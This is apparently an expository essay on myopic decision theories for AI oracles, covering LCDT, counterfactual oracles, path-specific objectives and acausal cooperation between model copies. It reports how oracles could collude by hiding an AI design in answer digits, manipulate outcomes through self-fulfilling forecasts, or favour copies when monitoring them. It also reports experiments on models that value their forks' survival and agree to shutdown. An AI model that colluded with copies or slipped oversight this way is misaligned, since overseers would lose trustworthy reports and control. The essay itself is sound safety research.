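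The same loophole can undo the result about defecting in training. Suppose the overseer is an automated test that nobody has labelled as an agent, and the LCDT agent knows it is in training. It can then keep the run going by cooperating, without affecting anyone's decision. If its prior gives probability m to defecting in deployment, cooperating is worth 4m and defecting at once is worth 1, so it cooperates whenever m is above 1/4. An LCDT agent that expects to defect later will then cooperate in training, which is what its designers wanted to prevent.

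Holtman raised a different concern in the comments, with the example of a footballer who is better at shooting to the left. A goalkeeper who has watched earlier shots expects the ball to go left. If the agent's prior matches its record, LCDT treats the goalkeeper's expectation as fixed, and the agent may do best by shooting to the right. Holtman counted this as a kind of deception and suggested a random prior, which would leave the agent no expectation to exploit. Shimi didn't think it was deception, because the shot openly reveals what the agent wants. The example only works if the goalkeeper has learned from earlier shots. Holtman's first version had a single shot with no observation beforehand, and he accepted that LCDT would have nothing to cut there.

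This example needs a different prior from Example A. A random prior makes it harder for the footballer to exploit what others expect, but it makes the oracle's forecast 2.5 points too high. A prior that matches the oracle's habits makes the forecast accurate but lets the footballer exploit those expectations. The prior may not have mattered in the original benchmarks, but a designer would have to choose it for the particular task.

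### Counterfactual planning and the first link

Holtman had already published a more general version of the idea in January 2021, with the blank-screen oracle as one case. A counterfactual planner works out its best action in a planning world, which is paired with a learning world, a diagram of its real situation and how it gathers data. Its designers deliberately make the planning world wrong in some chosen respect, whereas most designers would want it to be as accurate as possible.

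Holtman gives a recipe for making an agent indifferent to some feature of the world. The designer draws an accurate planning world, finds every path that runs from the agent's decisions through that feature to its reward, and breaks those paths by deleting or rerouting arrows. LCDT can be read as applying this recipe to other agents' decisions. Holtman described LCDT agents as a subset of counterfactual planners, and treated the choice of prior as a setting that designers could adjust to trade safety against usefulness.

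In one of Holtman's examples, people can send an agent a new reward function through a terminal. The current function gives one point per paperclip, and the agent can either make ten paperclips or use the terminal itself to enter a function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points. If its planning world is accurate, the agent enters the new function. Holtman reroutes the arrows so that the current function also scores every later step. The agent then gains nothing by tampering, so it makes paperclips. Here the current reward function replaces the missing input, as the prior does in LCDT.

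This agent is indifferent only to the signal from the terminal, so it might still take the terminal apart for scrap metal, as Holtman points out. Similarly, an LCDT agent ignores its effect on what people decide but can still change what their decisions lead to. In Collman's example, someone has to press one of two buttons, and the agent swaps the wiring so that each button does the other's job, while assuming it can't influence which button the person presses. Shimi replied that the agent would do this openly, since it wouldn't expect hiding the change to affect anyone.

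Holtman observed that a counterfactual oracle breaks the first link in the chain from an answer to the human decisions that follow, whereas LCDT breaks the last. In Example A, the chain from the forecast to the donors has only one link, so both designs break it. They still give different answers, 0.3 for the counterfactual oracle and 0.45 for LCDT with a uniform prior, because the counterfactual oracle imagines donors who see no forecast, while LCDT imagines donors who respond to an average over possible forecasts. Data for LCDT is easier to collect here, since developers can learn how donors react from ordinary published forecasts and don't need to hide any.

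In longer chains, LCDT cuts only the last link before each human decision, so an agent that runs machinery can still plan through the physical effects of its actions. Cutting the first link would make those actions look useless. For an oracle, the remaining links can be a weakness. Suppose that software makes all the donations in Example A, through standing orders that respond to the forecast exactly as the donors did. If the developers hide the forecast from the software as well as from people, the counterfactual oracle still forecasts 0.3. An LCDT oracle announces 0, as a score maximiser would, because there is no decision node and so no link is cut.

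The same thing happens if people make the donations but the oracle's model represents them as a single quantity, such as demand for the campaign, and labels no agent. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that all of LCDT's guarantees disappear when the labels are missing, for example when an agent models a human as a mechanism with no part that counts as an agent. They hoped that language models would pick up the concept of an agent from human writing. They also suggested training the model to copy how people apply the concept, since people tend to see agents where there are none. Extra labels would make the model somewhat less useful, but that is better than missing an agent and losing LCDT's protection.

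## Whether a model can coherently believe it influences no one

An LCDT agent plans as though nothing it does will change what anyone decides. In the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Collman argued that an agent acting in the real world can't believe this without either thinking itself powerless or contradicting itself.

### The burnt kite

The argument has four steps:

1. Almost any act with consequences changes, at least slightly, what other people will later be able to do.
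2. LCDT cuts every link from the agent's act into other people's decisions. This covers the options they will have as well as the option they pick.
3. When the agent considers an act, it must therefore assume that everyone's options stay as its prior already had them.
4. So the agent must either conclude that the act does nothing, or accept a picture of the world in which the act has happened and people still have the options it took away.

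In Collman's example, an LCDT agent meets someone flying a kite and can either remark on the lovely day or burn the kite. The flyer can then move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily, but can only gesticulate if the kite has been burned. Suppose the agent's prior probability of burning the kite is 10%. It then believes there is a 90% chance that the flyer has all three options, and it must keep that belief even while considering burning the kite. If the flyer chooses evenly among the available options, the agent expects with 60% probability that the flyer will move the kite left or right even after the agent has burned it.

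Collman accepted that part of what LCDT assumes is harmless. An agent can coherently suppose that people ignore its acts when they choose among their options, because that only requires an odd view of how people think, but it can't coherently suppose that people have options they lack.

Example A is mostly a harmless case. When the oracle evaluates announcing 0.45, it assumes donors who respond to some other number. Such donors would be strange but possible (they might have read an old copy of the forecast), and no forecast makes anyone unable to give. The argument is therefore stronger against a system that moves objects than against one that only publishes answers.

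### Two diagrams of one fact

Whether the agent thinks the kite survives depends on the structure of the diagram. If the kite's existence depends on whether the agent burned it, then the kite is gone, yet the flyer is still flying it. If the kite's existence depends instead on whether the flyer is able to fly it, the kite survives the fire, because the cut protects the flyer's abilities. The two diagrams give opposite answers after the cut, even though they agree about everything before it.

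The same thing happens with the agent that might delete itself to free up disk space. Deletion looks worthwhile if the diagram has an arrow straight from deletion to available space. But deletion seems to free nothing if the path goes through the space the agent's future self takes up and the diagram treats that future self as another agent.

Collman sketched a way to remove the contradiction by routing as much as possible through agents. The designer places a node for people's future options directly after the agent's decision, treats that node as part of an agent, and works out the rest of the world from it. The agent then predicts that its attempt to burn the kite will fail. Its beliefs are now consistent, but it thinks that most of its acts accomplish almost nothing, which is the other half of the original dilemma. Collman wasn't sure that anything useful would be left.

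### Four replies

Hubinger accepted the incoherence and asked what harm it would do. The incoherence exists only while the agent is deciding and doesn't affect what the agent learns. An agent that burned a kite would see it burn and update its model as any other agent would.

Collman answered that an agent which disregards its effects on people will accept any amount of harm to them for a tiny gain elsewhere, so it would behave unacceptably with almost any goal in almost any environment where such harm is possible. Hubinger didn't dispute this for agents in general. LCDT is supposed to stop an agent from hiding its faults, and he relied on a suitable goal to prevent the harm, which he thought wouldn't arise if the agent's only goal was to imitate a well-behaved process.

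Shimi denied any incoherence. On his account, the agent uses its world model to draw a diagram of the task, makes the cuts, and then decides using only the cut diagram. That diagram leaves out the knowledge that would show the cuts to be false, so the agent can't come across it while deciding. This explains how the agent can complete the calculation, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the two kite diagrams. Both are accurate before the cuts, yet the agent will act differently depending on which one it happened to draw, and it won't notice anything wrong.

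Holtman made a related point about causal models, which always return a score for any act they are given. In his example of the burnt kite, the model projects a person miming, making all the right gestures and perhaps holding a rope with nothing on the end. He called this weird but not incoherent, and thought of coherence as a matter of degree. He worried that the score might be garbage, because a learned model that has never seen anyone fly a missing kite has to extrapolate, and may do so badly enough to recommend something dangerous.

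Holtman's own counterfactual planners mostly avoid this because he edits the part of the model that represents the software the agent's computer will run, and leaves the physical world outside the computer unchanged. A computer could run different software. Collman largely agreed with him, and explained that by "incoherent" he had meant only that the model doesn't correspond to any distribution over real worlds.

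Byrnes compared the kite to the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle in which a hidden lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer. A CDT agent in that puzzle may expect cancer if it smokes, but doesn't count this as a reason against smoking, because smoking isn't the cause. An LCDT agent might similarly expect the kite-flying to stop if it burns the kite, but attribute this to something other than the fire. The kite story is absurd, though, while the lesion story is plausible. Byrnes doubted that a mind could reason about causes well enough to build the diagram, yet fail to see that every link someone had cut from it belonged there.

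Hubinger responded that the agent should know that the links exist but "shouldn't care about that". It also wouldn't decide to abandon LCDT, since it would have to do so by changing its own later decisions, and under LCDT it doesn't count its influence on those decisions.

### Disbelief and indifference

This response describes a different agent from the one in the original proposal, which assumes that other people's decisions are independent of its own. The two agents can score acts identically, since both hold other people's behaviour fixed. But the original agent is mistaken about its influence, and better evidence or reasoning might correct it. Byrnes's objection doesn't apply to an agent that simply doesn't care about its influence, because that agent has made no mistake.

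Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) worked out the indifferent version in detail in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the world into a robust part and a "delicate" part, which contains things that are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. They want an agent that may still affect the delicate part but won't use it as a means to anything.

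Write a for the act under consideration, ā for a default act, and Z for the delicate part of the world. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of

U(a, Z_a),

where Z_a is the delicate part as it would be after a. A path-specific objective replaces this with

U(a, Z_ā).

When the designers compute the training score, they include the effects of the action a that don't pass through the delicate part, but they set the delicate part to what it would have been under the default. Because they make this substitution only in the score, the agent's beliefs about the world can stay accurate.

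The default has the same role as the prior in LCDT. If the donors' response is the delicate part of Example A, any default act leads to the same forecast as an LCDT prior that is certain of that act. Farquhar and colleagues suggest taking the default from a policy that the designers trust. If the designers can't simulate the results of such a policy, they can use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or hold that part at its present value.

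In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. When the person's position is treated as the delicate part, the agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it sees no gain in pushing them and takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent notices and takes the short way. They tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43 because it used the open path after these accidents.

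An LCDT agent would be less considerate here, because a person's position isn't a decision and so LCDT doesn't protect it. If the agent thinks it has more than a 10% chance of taking the short way at its next step, it will prefer barging to going round for a single point. LCDT protects every labelled decision and nothing else, whereas designers can use path-specific objectives to protect anything they think to name.

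Indifference doesn't fully remove the problem of the burnt kite. The agent no longer has to believe anything contradictory, but someone still has to assign a value to U(a, Z_ā), which here means scoring a world in which a person is flying a burnt kite. This value can also be hard to measure. An act may change a variable that affects the score both directly and through the delicate part. The calculation then requires the variable to have one value for its direct effect and another for its effect through the delicate part, and no experiment can arrange both at once. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers must therefore rely on simulation or further assumptions for effects that extend beyond a single time step.

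Their method also doesn't prevent side effects. It is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that an agent with no interest in changing it is unlikely to harm it much. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who knows where to press but survives being used as a mallet.

Their other experiment simulated a recommendation system and assumed that users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift. Even random recommendations caused some. Collman's complaint about harm to bystanders therefore applies to a model that is indifferent to its influence as much as to one that believes it has none.

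### Rewiring the buttons

The agent that swaps the wiring of two buttons avoids the kite problem because it changes only what the other person's choice leads to, not their options or the choice itself.

Suppose the person will press the first button with probability 0.9, and the agent gets a point if the second button's result follows. The agent expects 0.1 points from leaving the wires alone and 0.9 from swapping them. These figures are correct as long as the person doesn't find out about the swap. If they find out, they will press the other button, and the agent doesn't account for that. So the plan works only if the swap goes unnoticed, even though the agent doesn't try to hide it.

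Collman agreed with Shimi that developers could often catch such an open swap in training, but added that if they repeatedly correct the swaps they notice, the agent is left with the ones they don't. An agent that never tries to deceive people can therefore still end up with habits that deceive them.

Collman thought that LCDT would also have to make the agent ignore its influence on the results of other people's decisions. A predictor couldn't work under that rule. The oracle's score in Example A depends on whether the appeal succeeds, which is a result of the donors' decisions. If the oracle had to ignore its influence on everything downstream of the donors, it would have to ignore the effect of its forecast on its own score, and every forecast would look equally good. Hubinger explained to Collman that LCDT lets an agent affect things that other agents also affect, provided that the influence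 doesn't run through those agents. Every prediction task relies on this permission. The permission also lets an agent change what other people's decisions lead to, but a system that only publishes predictions has few ways to do that.

### People as mechanisms

LCDT's protection also depends on the model labelling people as agents. Holtman noted that many world models use a single node to represent a large part of the environment, including vases, conveyor belts and people. Designers could split such a node to separate out the people. He thought even imperfect labels would suppress some kinds of manipulation.

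Another commenter expected the labels to fail once a model became intelligent enough. The model might accept that it can never influence an agent, then discover inputs to certain "deterministic biological neural nets" that make useful things happen. It might also accept that it can't influence its future self, then change a few logic gates in a processor. Shimi replied that a proper LCDT agent learns these regularities but ignores them when it makes decisions. This requires the model to recognise when it has split an agent into parts, and to keep the label when it describes a person as a nervous system. Shimi and Hubinger had only preliminary ideas about how to ensure this.

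Example A shows why a model might come to use the wrong description. With a uniform prior, an oracle that labels the donors as agents has an expected Brier loss of 0.245, while one that represents them as "demand" has a loss of 0.20. If training rewards the total score, it favours the second oracle, which does not represent the donors as agents.

### Simulating people without creating any

Collman's worry about simulated people raises a similar difficulty inside the model. Suppose an LCDT agent is considering a change to its simulation that would affect the result by two paths, one of them through a simulated person. The agent may conclude from the path without the person that some outcome is 99% likely, but it must keep its prior of 50% for the path through the person.

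Collman doubted that the agent could avoid this, as Hubinger hoped, by predicting people without creating any agents. A simulation that gives the same response as a person to every input behaves like an agent whenever the person does. It can be an agent even if no single component of it is one, because the same is true of a human being, and LCDT must still keep the agent from manipulating humans. A test for agents broad enough to protect people will therefore also apply to any sufficiently faithful simulation of them.

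Collman saw one possible gap in this argument. A predictor often needs to predict only a small part of someone's behaviour, and that part may not amount to an agent. In Example B, the model needs a probability for one choice between two transit designs, and it could get a good one without running anything that resembles a person. Such shortcuts are much harder to find when the model has to imitate the whole of HCH.

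An LCDT agent that doesn't aim to create agents might still create one by accident while adjusting its simulation for some other purpose. Collman considered a looser rule that numbers LCDT agents and lets each keep its links to higher-numbered ones, so that it could safely build some helpers. He doubted that the rule would work, and it wouldn't prevent such accidents.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

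LCDT also needs a prior over the agent's own decisions, including the one it is making now. Philosophers debated whether such probabilities make sense long before anyone proposed LCDT.

Some philosophers hold that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes a weak version of this view from a strong one. On the weak version, an agent who is choosing can't give any of the options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, the agent can't give them probabilities at all. The best-known defenders of the strong version are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, who both start from the idea that the odds at which someone will bet reveal their probabilities.

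Spohn argues that nobody has settled odds for their own acts. Suppose you are choosing between red and white wine, and white is worth 5 more to you. Someone offers you a bet that you will choose red. If the bet costs 10 and pays 20, or costs 90 and pays 100, you gain 10 by drinking red. That is more than the 5 you lose by giving up white, so you should take the bet and drink red. A bet that costs 1 and pays 4 has by far the best odds, but you should refuse it because it gains you only 3. Your willingness to bet depends on the gain and not on the odds, so it can't be used to measure a probability.

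Hájek replies in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that this counts against measuring probabilities by bets. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake. Similarly, a bet on one's own choice interferes with the probability it is supposed to measure. Example A has the same problem, because announcing a probability changes it.

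Spohn also argued that such probabilities are useless, because a person picks the act they like best, however likely they were to pick it. Levi had a further argument, which he restated in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), a reply to Rabinowicz. He held that if I assign probabilities to my options, I must be certain that I will choose rationally. Then only the rational options are possible for me, and a rule of rational choice has nothing left to exclude. Hájek answers that rational people needn't be so sure of themselves. Even someone who is certain of choosing well may have to work out which choice that is.

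Some of this dispute may be verbal. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the two sides often differ over what to call an intention, a prediction or a belief. But the strong version, which bans assigning probabilities to one's own acts, would matter a great deal for a predictor because, as Hájek points out, the ban extends to everything one thinks is connected to those acts. An oracle that could not assign a probability to its own forecast could not assign one to the success of the appeal either, at least until it had settled on an answer.

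Ordinary decision theories could still work if agents were barred from assigning probabilities to their own acts. Rabinowicz notes that such an agent can still have probabilities for what follows from each act, and those are enough for a choice. LCDT also requires probabilities for the agent's own acts, because it uses them to fill in other people's responses.

LCDT also uses an agent's probabilities for its own acts in a way that some defenders of such probabilities rule out. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes one defender who agrees that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". This defender sees no danger in probabilities for acts as long as they aren't used to calculate any act's expected utility, but LCDT uses them directly in that calculation. In Example A, the oracle that is certain it will announce 1 concludes that it should announce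 0.70, so its certainty was misplaced.

Other theories let these probabilities guide the choice but keep revising them. Hájek describes one by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which an agent deliberates by raising the probability of whichever options currently look better than average, until the probabilities settle. Resetting the LCDT oracle's prior after each answer is a similar process, and the prior ends at 0.4.

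Treating the prior as other people's expectations avoids the dispute in some cases, since even Levi and Spohn allow an observer to predict what someone else will choose. Shimi explained the prior to Byrnes in roughly these terms, saying that the human already has some model of what the agent will do and that nothing the agent does now will change it. This works for the goalkeeper, who has watched earlier shots and must move before the next one, but not for the hospital's donors, who react after seeing the forecast. The donors may have had no expectation about the number, in which case the designers would have to make one up.

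## Copies that reason alike

Cutting causal links does not stop a model from treating its own answer as evidence of what its copies will say. Whether it acts on that evidence depends on its decision theory.

CDT ignores it. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains the difference with Newcomb's problem, the standard case in which the two theories disagree. One box holds $1,000 and another holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the second. A nearly perfect predictor has already put the million in the second box if it expected the agent to take only that one. Taking only the second box is strong evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends it. But the choice can't change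 what is already in the box, so CDT recommends taking both and gaining the extra $1,000.

### Example B with two copies

Suppose two cities are each choosing between two transit designs. A different copy of the model advises each city's planner on the risks, and neither copy sees the other's advice before writing its own. Each copy then reads the other's advice and forecasts what the planner who received it will choose. A single score covers both the advice and the forecast, so they count as one question.

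The losses are the same as in the original example (0.10 or 0.30 for the advice, 0.69 or 0.20 for the forecast), except that a copy's forecast gets easier when the other copy gives stock advice. The table shows one copy's total loss.

| This copy's advice | Other copy is honest | Other copy gives stock advice |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Stock | 0.99 | 0.50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Here, defecting means being honest, and the copies can cooperate with each other only in ways that make the planners worse off.

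A causal reasoner that cares only about its own score on this question gives honest advice, because this lowers its loss by 0.20 whatever the other copy does. Both copies then have a loss of 0.79. An equally myopic evidential reasoner expects the other copy to choose as it does. It gives the stock advice, because each copy's loss is 0.50 if both do that and 0.79 if both give honest advice.

The copies needn't be identical for this to happen. If they match with probability r, the expected loss is 0.30 + 0.49r for honest advice and 0.99 − 0.49r for stock advice. An evidential reasoner prefers the stock advice once r is above about 0.70.

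The problem depends on the single score, though. If the developers scored the advice and the forecast as separate questions, a copy with per-question myopia would compare only 0.10 with 0.30 when writing the advice, and it would be honest under either decision theory. The problem arises when the loss that a copy minimizes depends partly on what other copies have done.

### Why myopia needs a decision theory

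That condition is easy to meet when one oracle answers a series of questions, since its earlier answers may have made the current one easier or harder. The same table then applies, with the oracle's earlier self in place of the other copy.

Rubi and Johannes argue that for this reason the wrong decision theory can undo the benefits of myopia. They call an oracle acausal if it takes account of every dependence between its answer and the world, including its resemblance to copies and later versions of itself. Such an oracle might give an answer that looks worse with its other answers held fixed, because giving it is evidence that the oracle makes all its predictions in a way that helps the others, and so it expects to do better. They think this is especially likely if the oracle expects to be asked more questions before the first one resolves.

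They expect a causal oracle to be more likely to make an overt self-fulfilling prophecy at a critical moment, while an acausal one could manipulate events subtly over a long period by cooperating with its past and future copies. When a commenter asked why anyone needed to discuss decision rules if oracles would be myopic by default, the reply was that even guaranteed myopia would not solve this problem.

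LCDT gives the honest answer in the two-copy example. No arrow runs from one copy's advice to the other's, so the agent has no link to cut there. It ignores the correlation because, like a CDT agent, it treats its choice as an intervention. Rubi and Johannes therefore distinguish this protection from the one that the "lonely" part adds. The first protection would fail if the agent adjusted its prediction of its copies' answers to match each answer it considered, because it would then be reasoning evidentially.

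### Deals between oracles

Random erasure has the same gap, since hiding an answer prevents it from causing anything but doesn't stop other oracles from predicting it. In 2019, Armstrong described how two counterfactual oracles could exploit this. Suppose each oracle has its own users and a random device hides 1% of each oracle's answers. When one oracle's answer is hidden, and so earns a reward, people can still read the other's 99% of the time.

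Each oracle could therefore hide the design of a powerful AI in its answer, perhaps in the least significant digits. If people built that AI, it would arrange events so that the other oracle received the highest possible reward. An oracle gains nothing from the design it hides, but it hides one in exchange for the other oracle doing the same.

Let G be what each oracle gains from this deal when only its own answer is hidden. Let L be what it loses when both answers are hidden, because nobody builds anything and the distorted answer scores worse. The deal pays if

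0.99G > 0.01L,

so the gain only has to be about a hundredth of the loss. Making erasures rarer makes the deal more attractive.

Two causal oracles would not make this trade, but a developer may control only one oracle. Suppose the other oracle commits to sending its harmful message, and the causal oracle can foresee this by reading the other's code. The causal oracle then expects that, whenever its own answer counts, the AI built from the other's message will probably control the outcome. That AI can ensure that only a harmful answer scores well. The causal oracle therefore sends its harmful message too, because that is its best response.

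In Armstrong's remedy, the oracle first supposes that it and every copy or simulation of it will give some harmless default answer, and works out how everyone else would respond. It then holds those responses fixed and chooses the answer with the best causal effects. Another oracle that understands this procedure has no reason to send a harmful message, because it can't get one in return. In the two-copy example, the procedure leads to honest advice because honesty saves 0.20 whatever the default is.

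This remedy has drawbacks, which Armstrong acknowledged. The oracle falsely assumes that others will respond to the default instead of its real answer. It also turns down deals that would benefit it, so it has a reason to design a successor without the restriction. And an opponent could pretend that it will send its harmful message whatever happens, or another AI could have built it to do so in order to coerce the oracle. The oracle has to recognise such a commitment as a bargaining move, or it will treat the commitment as a fixed fact.

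A deal could also fail because several are possible and the oracles can't settle on one. People who can't communicate often solve this kind of problem by choosing an option that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this idea to study how models coordinate without communicating.

One objection to focusing on decision theory is that oracles could do the same damage without making a deal. A commenter imagined one oracle that predicts share prices and another that predicts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself. Both might produce numbers that encode the same dangerous AI. In each simulated world, the other oracle's numbers lead people to build that AI, which then makes the simulating oracle's numbers come true. This is a harmful case of the fixed points that several counterfactual oracles can reach, and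 neither myopia nor causal reasoning prevents it. The commenter suggested that each oracle should delete the output of every process in its simulation that has the same logical structure as itself, but admitted that such processes might be hard to define formally.

Correlations with earlier oracles could also undermine a single counterfactual oracle. Another commenter considered an answer that would persuade people to release oracles. Giving this answer is some evidence that earlier oracles in the same position gave it too, in which case one of them may already be free and about to release the others. So an evidential oracle might give the answer because doing so makes its own release seem more likely, even in the moments before the developers shut it down.

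### Oracles that may be simulations

Causal reasoning protects against these deals only if an oracle can identify which copy it is. Suppose the second copy in Example B writes its advice by exactly simulating the first copy and repeating the result. The first copy can't determine whether it is the original or the simulation, and its objective is to keep the original's loss low.

If it is the original, giving the stock advice adds 0.20 to its loss. If it is the simulation, giving the stock advice causes the second copy to do the same, which saves the original 0.49 on its forecast. Even a causal reasoner will therefore give the stock advice if it thinks the chance of being the simulation is above

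0.20 / (0.20 + 0.49),

or about 29%. An LCDT agent would still be honest here, because the simulation can help the original only by changing the second copy's decision, and LCDT cuts that link. Limiting how far ahead an agent plans is a weaker protection. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* lists uncertainty of this kind, under the name "anthropic uncertainty", among the reasons why a time limit can leave an agent with far-sighted incentives.

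An oracle with no interest in helping its copies could also be misled. A powerful AI somewhere else might run many simulations of the oracle's situation and decide what the correct answer is in each. Suppose that the counterfactual oracle in Example A thinks there is a 60% chance that it is in a simulation where the appeal always succeeds. Its best forecast is then

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.72,

although the appeal really has a 30% chance if nobody reads the forecast. The oracle is being honest and myopic, but it is mostly forecasting for a world that doesn't exist.

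Armstrong proposed telling the oracle exactly which machine it is and what time it is, and instructing it to behave as if this were true even if it isn't. A commenter objected that someone running a simulation could include the same instruction and still reward whatever answer they wanted. Another suggestion was to have the oracle assign such simulations zero probability. The commenter replied that the developers would have to build this into the oracle from the start, because nothing in ordinary training would make a learned predictor obey a sentence added to the question.

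### What models know about themselves

To use these correlations, a model must be able to predict what its copies will do. *Looking Inward* (2024) was an early test of this ability. The researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a stronger model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the stronger model did. The researchers then changed the first model's behaviour with further training that didn't describe the change, and its predictions about itself changed to match.

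By November 2026, developers were training this kind of ability directly as a safety tool. The system described earlier, for example, trains a Qwen model to answer questions about its own behavior. This helps oversight, but a model that predicts itself well can also predict its copies well.

A model that makes those predictions may not act on them. Anthropic notes that models inclined toward EDT might cooperate without interacting directly, which would make it riskier to use such a model to monitor its own copies. In 2024, Oesterheld and other researchers published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems to measure these inclinations, and found that models that were better at working out what each theory recommends also favoured EDT more. That result covers only older models, but *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tests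 of the newer Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same trend. These findings make it less likely that more capable models will ignore correlations of their own accord.

Answers to puzzles may not predict how a model behaves when it is working. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit of about 4,100 investigations, which measured how far the model considered only the direct causal effects of its actions where other considerations could apply. The results were in line with those for earlier models. In a different test, the model graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour and gave them about 0.1 points more out of 10 when told that another copy of Claude had produced them. A bias that small would rarely change a monitor's verdict, and it could come from favouritism instead of evidential reasoning.

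### Cooperating because the other player is similar

Kundu and colleagues studied the reasoning in the two-copy example more directly. They had nine language models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma, told them how similar the other player was on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten responses for each decision. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

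When models were told how similar the other player was to them, six always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but went back to defecting at higher scores, and GPT-4o chose largely at random throughout.

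The models' written reasoning suggests that the cooperation was mostly self-interested. They mentioned their own payoff at every level of similarity but rarely the players' combined welfare. At high levels of similarity, up to 96% of the reasoning contained the idea that similar players should expect to make the same choice. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would match them, much like r in Example B.

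Kundu and colleagues also formalized this reasoning. Let b be the probability that if one player changes its strategy, the other will make the same change. In the two-copy example, switching from honest to stock advice loses 0.20 and is expected to save 0.49b, so it is worthwhile if b is above about 0.41. This agrees with the earlier threshold of 0.70, because copies that would otherwise match half the time by chance will match about 70% of the time when b is 0.41.

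Cooperation became much harder in a game with more than two players. Even if b is 0.9, the chance that ten other players all follow one player's change is only about 35%, assuming they do so independently. So a large group of similar oracles may find it harder to make a deal than two exact copies.

Gemini and Claude cooperated more at higher similarity scores even when the prompt said the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as noise, yet at a score of 100% DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. A deal between oracles therefore depends less on real similarity than the theory suggests, since a model might act on a resemblance that doesn't exist. The experiment gave models the similarity score in the prompt, whereas a predictor would have to detect the resemblance by itself.

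*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) measured the similarity of models' internal representations instead of using a stated similarity score. The researchers had 23 models play games in all 276 possible pairings, including each model with itself, and found more cooperation between models with similar representations. This doesn't establish that the models reasoned from their similarity, because similar models may also understand each other more easily.

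### Caring about copies

Models might cooperate with copies of themselves because they want those copies to do well, and causal reasoning wouldn't prevent this. In the two-copy example, giving the stock advice raises a copy's own loss by 0.20 but lowers the other's by 0.49. A CDT agent will therefore give the stock advice if it weights the other copy's loss more than about 41% as heavily as its own.

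Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tried to separate these motives. They placed three models in a simulated economy where each had to earn credits to cover its computing, which cost 10 credits a round. A model would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. The models chose between packages that set the work and pay for themselves and another model. The researchers varied what they said about the other model, such as whether it had the same weights or similar goals.

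GPT Sol 5.6 valued credits for a "continuation" or "fork" of itself as much as its own. If that concern carried over to losses on predictions, it would be more than enough to produce the stock advice in Example B. But the model often agreed to be shut down so that a continuation could receive 10,000 extra credits, and almost never agreed to do so for a fork. The two descriptions differed only in that one word, so its concern for copies depended heavily on the framing.

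To test for cooperation based on predictability, Perrault and Wilder told the models that they were in an evaluation that would run many times under different conditions, and that success meant a high average number of credits. A model that expected its copies to choose as it did would therefore have a reason to help them. GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative and mostly maximised their own immediate credits. Only Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour copies of itself over other models. It had been generous to almost everyone in the ordinary version of the task, so its generosity to copies there was not evidence that it reasoned this way.

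Perrault and Wilder caution that current models' behaviour in this area changes easily with the prompt and may not carry over to other settings. They add that motives are hard to identify after the fact. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, some agents appeared to give up their own chances of success to help the group. They might have valued the group's success for its own sake, or helped because similar agents had similar goals and could coordinate easily.

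Reading a model's reasoning only partly reveals its motives. Perrault and Wilder found that GLM 5.3's full written reasoning usually mentioned the motives that its choices revealed. For GPT Sol 5.6, they could see only summaries of the reasoning, and some of these barely reflected clear changes in behaviour. To learn whether a predictor is cooperating with its copies, a developer would therefore also need to vary what the predictor knows about them and see whether its answers change.

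## Whether training produces the restriction

A developer can't write any of these restrictions directly into a neural network. The developer chooses the data, the loss and the update rule, which determine the model that training produces. If a restricted predictor and a score maximiser do equally well in training, the result could be either.

### The same score in training

Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical records. Nobody read its forecasts before the recorded events happened, so no forecast affected an outcome. The best policy under a proper scoring rule is then to state the true probability, and every predictor described so far does that. The predictors behave differently only when people start reading the forecasts.

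Suppose that the records for Example A cover many past appeals, each with a 30% chance of success because nobody had published a forecast.

| Predictor | Forecast on the records | Forecast once donors will read it |
|---|---|---|
| Score maximiser | 0.30 | 0 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Stop-gradient predictor | 0.30 | 0.40 |
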